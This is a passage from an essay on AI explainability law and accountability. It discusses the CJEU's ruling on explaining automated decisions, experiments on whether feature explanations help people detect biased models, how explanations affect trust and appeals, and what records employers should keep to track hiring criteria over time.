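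Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) are more sceptical. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, they worked out what several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability, require of explanation methods. They concluded that each area requires different properties and that current methods do not fully meet the requirements of any of them. They found it particularly hard to establish whether an explanation is correct and how confident anyone can be in it.

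The CJEU's wording supports the view that explanations must be correct. An explanation of the principles "actually applied" can't come from a second model that only usually agrees with the one that made the decision. This is a serious objection to LIME and to the reasons a language model writes for its own decisions. It is a much weaker objection to exact SHAP values, or to a counterfactual that the company has checked by rerunning the model, because both describe the model that made the decision.

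A legal duty to explain a decision can be unclear even when the calculations are exact. If a court ordered an employer to rank the factors in an automated hiring decision by influence, the ranking could depend on whether the employer compared the applicant with everyone who applied or only with those it invited to interview. Either ranking would seem to comply, so the employer could choose the one that suited it. A court could prevent this by specifying the comparison or requiring the employer to disclose it.

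Counterfactuals avoid this problem but can leave out too much. The CJEU requires that people be able to understand which of their data a company used, but "without the career gap, you would have had an interview" does not mention the test or the experience requirement. It seems safest to read the court's remark about varying the data as adding to this legal requirement, not replacing it. The employer would then list all three features and add the counterfactual.

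That is enough if the applicant wants to show that she never had a career gap, but it gives her almost nothing if she suspects that the employer treats women's gaps more harshly than men's, because she would need to know about other people's applications. This is more than a practical difficulty, since Günther and colleagues proved that a local explanation can reveal nothing about how a complex model treats anyone else.

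In the title of a post, the legal scholar Ljubiša Metikoš called *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* a "Pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest AI decisions (cited in Metikoš, 2025). One reason to agree is that CK had already received an explanation, and it was apparently wrong. The expert wanted her to be able to check the next one. The judgment entitles her to a true explanation, but if the evidence for it contains trade secrets or other people's data, she may need a regulator or a judge to check it.

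## Whether explanations make decision-makers accountable

Since January 2026, anyone has been able to read the coefficients in the French family-benefits fund's risk score, but readers can't make the fund defend the coefficients or stop using them. The Conseil d'État can, so the court case makes the fund accountable in a way that publication did not.

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, audit office or journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency can give a forum the information it needs, but Bovens doesn't count it as accountability because it doesn't guarantee that any particular body will examine the information.

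He includes the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and don't have to come from the forum. Many ombudsmen can't punish anyone but still get people redress, and audit offices usually rely on parliament to enforce their findings.

By this definition the accountable party is the employer that uses a hiring model, not the model. A rejected applicant is a weak forum, since she can complain but usually can't force the employer to answer. The argument that explanations make decision-makers accountable therefore needs four premises:

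1. Holding someone accountable for a decision requires knowing how they made it.
2. Explanations supply that knowledge.
3. The people who receive explanations can use them.
4. Somebody can act on what those people find.

### Judging by results

A forum can sometimes hold a decision-maker to account without knowing how it reached its decision, as the groups that test nightclubs do. A regulator could fine every employer that invites women at less than 80% of the rate for men. Each employer would then have a strong motive to examine its own model and work out what had gone wrong, even if the regulator never saw the model.

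Results can mislead, though. An audit of selection rates alone would have found no problem with the American health algorithm, which was flawed because it predicted cost instead of health needs. Results are also of little use to one rejected applicant, who can't calculate a rate from a single decision.

Bovens's definition of accountability requires the actor to justify its conduct, including its choice of what to predict and where to set the threshold. So a forum needs to know how the employer designed and used the system, but not always how the model weighs each feature.

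### What an explanation leaves out

Most explanation methods show how a system works, which a forum can more easily do without than knowledge of what the system is for. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, distinguish "mechanistic" information, such as feature weights, from "intentional" information, such as a system's purpose. They argue that people need both and that research on explainable AI has mostly concentrated on the first. They want explanations to include justifications, which describe the norms and values behind a system's use.

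An employer can calculate that a career gap lowered an applicant's score by 1.8 points compared with the average applicant. To justify that deduction, the employer would have to tell her why it penalises gaps. It might say that people with gaps do worse at the job. This explanation could be as self-serving as any other, but it is a factual claim, so a court could ask for evidence.

Explanations can fail even as accounts of a model. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that explanations may create an "illusion of accountability". They list seven faults: an explanation can be unfaithful, irrelevant, unstable, incoherent, unnecessary or cherry-picked, or it can reveal private or proprietary information. In their example of cherry-picking, a bank truthfully tells a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had earned more than $3,000, had been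 in her job ten years longer and had asked for $100,000 less. It doesn't tell her that it would also have approved the loan if she were a man.

The researchers drew the list from their experience and reading, and they call for studies of how often each fault occurs and how much harm it does. The list is therefore a useful checklist, but it is not evidence that most explanations are bad. Some of the faults are easy to prevent, but cherry-picking is not, because each chosen explanation is correct on its own.

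Martens and colleagues think people who receive explanations currently have to judge their quality for themselves. The researchers would prefer developers to disclose the risks to regulators beforehand.

### Whether people notice what an explanation shows

A correct explanation is useful only if someone can draw the right conclusion from it. Most experiments on this put people in the position of an official who receives advice from a model. Many legal safeguards depend on human reviewers in the same position.

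In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features, and both versions predicted the same price for nearly every apartment. Some participants saw the coefficients, while others saw only the predicted price.

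People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than other participants did on ordinary apartments, where they would have done better on average by copying the model.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its price was far too high. Participants who could see the model's coefficients corrected the price less than those who couldn't, even though the coefficients showed the cause of the mistake. The result was the same in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

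The extra information probably distracted people from the unusual apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note identifying the unusual apartments, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared.

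In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether people notice unfair criteria. They asked 350 participants to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. One version of the model used gender directly, and the other used the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. In each round of ten applicants, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women.

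Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction. The chart made them more likely to recognise the model as unfair if it used gender, but not if it used university. Whichever feature the model used, people with the chart accepted fewer women than people without it, so their decisions were less fair. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the chart helped people to rationalise the model's advice. The decisions were also more accurate, but the researchers had assigned genders so that women in the data repaid less often, which means that accepting fewer women could itself improve accuracy.

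After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model had favoured men. They also told some of those who saw universities which ones were associated with women. For the model that used university, the chart and disclosures together led people to accept more women and made their decisions fairer. Without the chart, learning about both the bias and the universities made people more likely to call the model unfair, but didn't make their decisions significantly fairer. People seemed to need to know both that the model was biased and where to look for the bias in each case.

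Even trained professionals can fail to correct for a biased AI model when explanations reveal its flaws. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised survey in which clinicians diagnosed patients from case descriptions with the help of AI models, some of them systematically biased. The biased models seriously reduced the clinicians' accuracy. Explanations showing that these models relied on irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80, did not help the clinicians recover that accuracy, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

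Warning people about bias may work better than showing them features. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal training to grant or deny parole. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with AI recommendations, and some with recommendations and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers assigned each criminal history to both men and women and to both Black and White candidates, so differences in the records couldn't explain differences in treatment.

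With the bias chart, participants showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias than when they decided alone. But the recommendations were already balanced between groups, and adding the chart improved fairness only marginally. The researchers had also generated the bias figures at random, so the experiment shows that a warning can change how people decide, but not that it helps them find a real bias.

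Unlike all these participants, an applicant can recognise a mistake about her own history, but she is much less able to notice a proxy or a badly chosen target.

### Trust and the decision to appeal

An applicant who does find a mistake still needs someone with power over the employer. Few people would go as far as CK, who took the refusal of a €10 phone contract to the EU's highest court. One complaint can benefit everyone in the same position, as hers did, but only if some people complain, and explanations may make them less likely to.

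Researchers in Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. The UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release about the study, gives these averages on seven-point scales:

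| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The press release's title overstates the result. If the scales ran from 1 to 7, emotional confidence stayed below the midpoint of 4 even with an explanation, and participants still leaned towards appealing. They were also imagining a case, and people who had really lost one might react differently.

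The researchers see the increase in trust as good for the legitimacy of courts, but that depends on whether the trust is deserved. The groups got different kinds of explanation, but the study did not vary whether the explanations were true. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust, and a polite but false explanation could presumably make people feel respected too.

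Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. The table uses invented appeal rates to compare an explanation that reassures everybody equally with one that helps people recognise mistakes.

| | Wrong refusals appealed | Correct refusals appealed | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 of 100 | 540 of 900 | 600 |
| Explanation that reassures everybody | 40 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 400 |
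| Explanation that reveals mistakes | 90 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 360 |

Both explanations reduce the number of appeals, but the first lets 20 more wrong refusals go unreviewed, while the second brings 30 more to a reviewer's attention. An agency that counted only appeals would consider both a success. To tell them apart, researchers would have to include wrong decisions and false explanations in their experiments and measure who appeals. If people don't know whether an explanation is accurate, extra trust mostly benefits the organisation that gave it.

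Teaching people about AI might not make them more sceptical. In the pilot for *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), people who knew more about AI tended to rate automated decisions as fairer (a correlation of 0.35) and the decision-maker as more trustworthy (0.48). These correlations don't show whether the better-informed people were better at telling good decisions from bad ones.

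### Whether algorithms should explain more than people do

Human officials also make decisions that nobody can fully explain. The philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors argue that demanding more transparency from algorithms than from people is a double standard. We accept a judge's reasons when they refer to her beliefs and aims, even though people are often wrong about why they decided something. On this view, an algorithm's decisions need only come with reasons of the same kind.

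One practical objection to requiring detailed explanations only for automated decisions is that an employer could avoid the duty by going back to managers who reject people on a hunch. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that human review in government also has "deep problems", and that AI could improve accuracy where officials make many errors and treat similar cases differently. A strict standard for algorithms could delay such improvements.

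The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend holding algorithms to a stricter standard than people in some situations. One reason to agree with them is that a large company can use a single formula to decide every application, so one bad criterion excludes the same people throughout the company. Managers' prejudices differ, so an applicant rejected by one may do better with another. A formula is also much easier to test. An employer can rerun an application without a career gap in a fraction of a second, but a manager who has seen the gap can't decide again as if she hadn't.

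Many people seem to expect more of machines than of human decision-makers. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found in two experiments that people regard proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than those before a human judge. The difference shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) report the same perception in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, a study of sentencing, bail and arbitration with 7,651 participants. These findings give courts a reason to be careful about public confidence, but they don't show that machine decisions are less fair, or that interpretable ones are fairer.

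The two sides are easier to reconcile if the duty to give reasons is separate from the duty to allow tests. People who make important decisions should justify their criteria whether or not they use a computer. It is also reasonable to require those who use one to run tests that would be impossible on a human decision-maker, because the tests take little effort.

Holding only algorithms to a higher standard would also miss much of how people and algorithms decide together. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on criminal courts, finds that AI tools have had modest or no effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If judges mostly follow their own judgement, a defendant would learn little about why she is in jail from even a perfect explanation of her risk score.

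### Keeping track of criteria over time

An explanation usually covers one decision on one date. Lenders retrain their models, employers change thresholds, and the mix of applicants changes too. A forum that wants to know whether a career gap counts for more than it did two years ago needs records that let it compare old and new decisions.

| What the employer records | What a reviewer can do with it |
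|---|---|
| Model version | Rerun the model that made the decision |
| Inputs used and their values | Find wrong entries and features that the employer has added or dropped |
| Score and threshold | Separate a change in the model from a change in the cut-off |
| Attributions with a fixed baseline | Follow a feature's contribution from one version to the next |
| Overrides and the reasons for them | Check how often, and for whom, a person changed the result |
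| Outcomes by group | Compare invitation rates over time |

For a language model, the version has to include the employer's instructions.

The baseline must be fixed because attributions can change while the model stays the same. SHAP compares an applicant with the average, which shifts when different people apply. Suppose 10% of applicants in the first year have an employment gap, and layoffs raise this to 40% in the second. The employer doesn't change the formula until the third year, when it raises the penalty for a gap from two points to three.

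| Year | Applicants with a gap | Coefficient | Attribution, current applicants as baseline | Attribution, first-year applicants as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −2 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| 2 | 40% | −2 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| 3 | 40% | −3 | −1.8 | −2.7 |

With current applicants as the baseline, the penalty for a gap seems to fall by a third in the second year, although a gap still takes two points off an applicant's score. The attribution shrinks because gaps are now more common among applicants. In the third year the penalty increases and the attribution returns to −1.8, so a reviewer who compared it with the first year would conclude that nothing had changed. With the fixed baseline, the attribution changes only when the penalty does.

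A fixed baseline gradually goes out of date. An applicant in the third year may want to know how she compares with her current competitors, and the current baseline is better for that. An employer can report both if it labels them. For more complicated models, it would have to store the whole set of reference cases. It should also store the random seed, because approximate SHAP values can change between runs.

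Even a perfect series of score attributions would not show a change in the threshold, such as the drop from 6 to 5 that stops a career gap from ruling anyone out.

Outcomes can also change when the model and the threshold stay the same. Suppose that in the second year the share with a gap rises from 15% to 60% among women and from 5% to 20% among men, while experience and test results don't change. The same screen now invites 10% of women and 20% of men, and the adverse impact ratio falls from 0.89 to 0.50. The employer can truthfully say that it changed nothing, but a forum could still ask why it kept using the screen once it had these figures.

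Overrides matter because the model's output may not be the final decision. If managers invite some of the men with career gaps whom the model rejected, but none of the women, the unfairness appears only in the overrides. A very low override rate would also cast doubt on a claim that people make the decisions, but it wouldn't disprove the claim, since managers may have good reasons to agree with the model.

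Applicants may not want to give the data on sex or ethnicity needed to compare groups in such a record. Because the employer writes the record, a reviewer also needs some protection against later changes, such as a cryptographic commitment. Finally, somebody must have the right to demand the record and the staff to read it.
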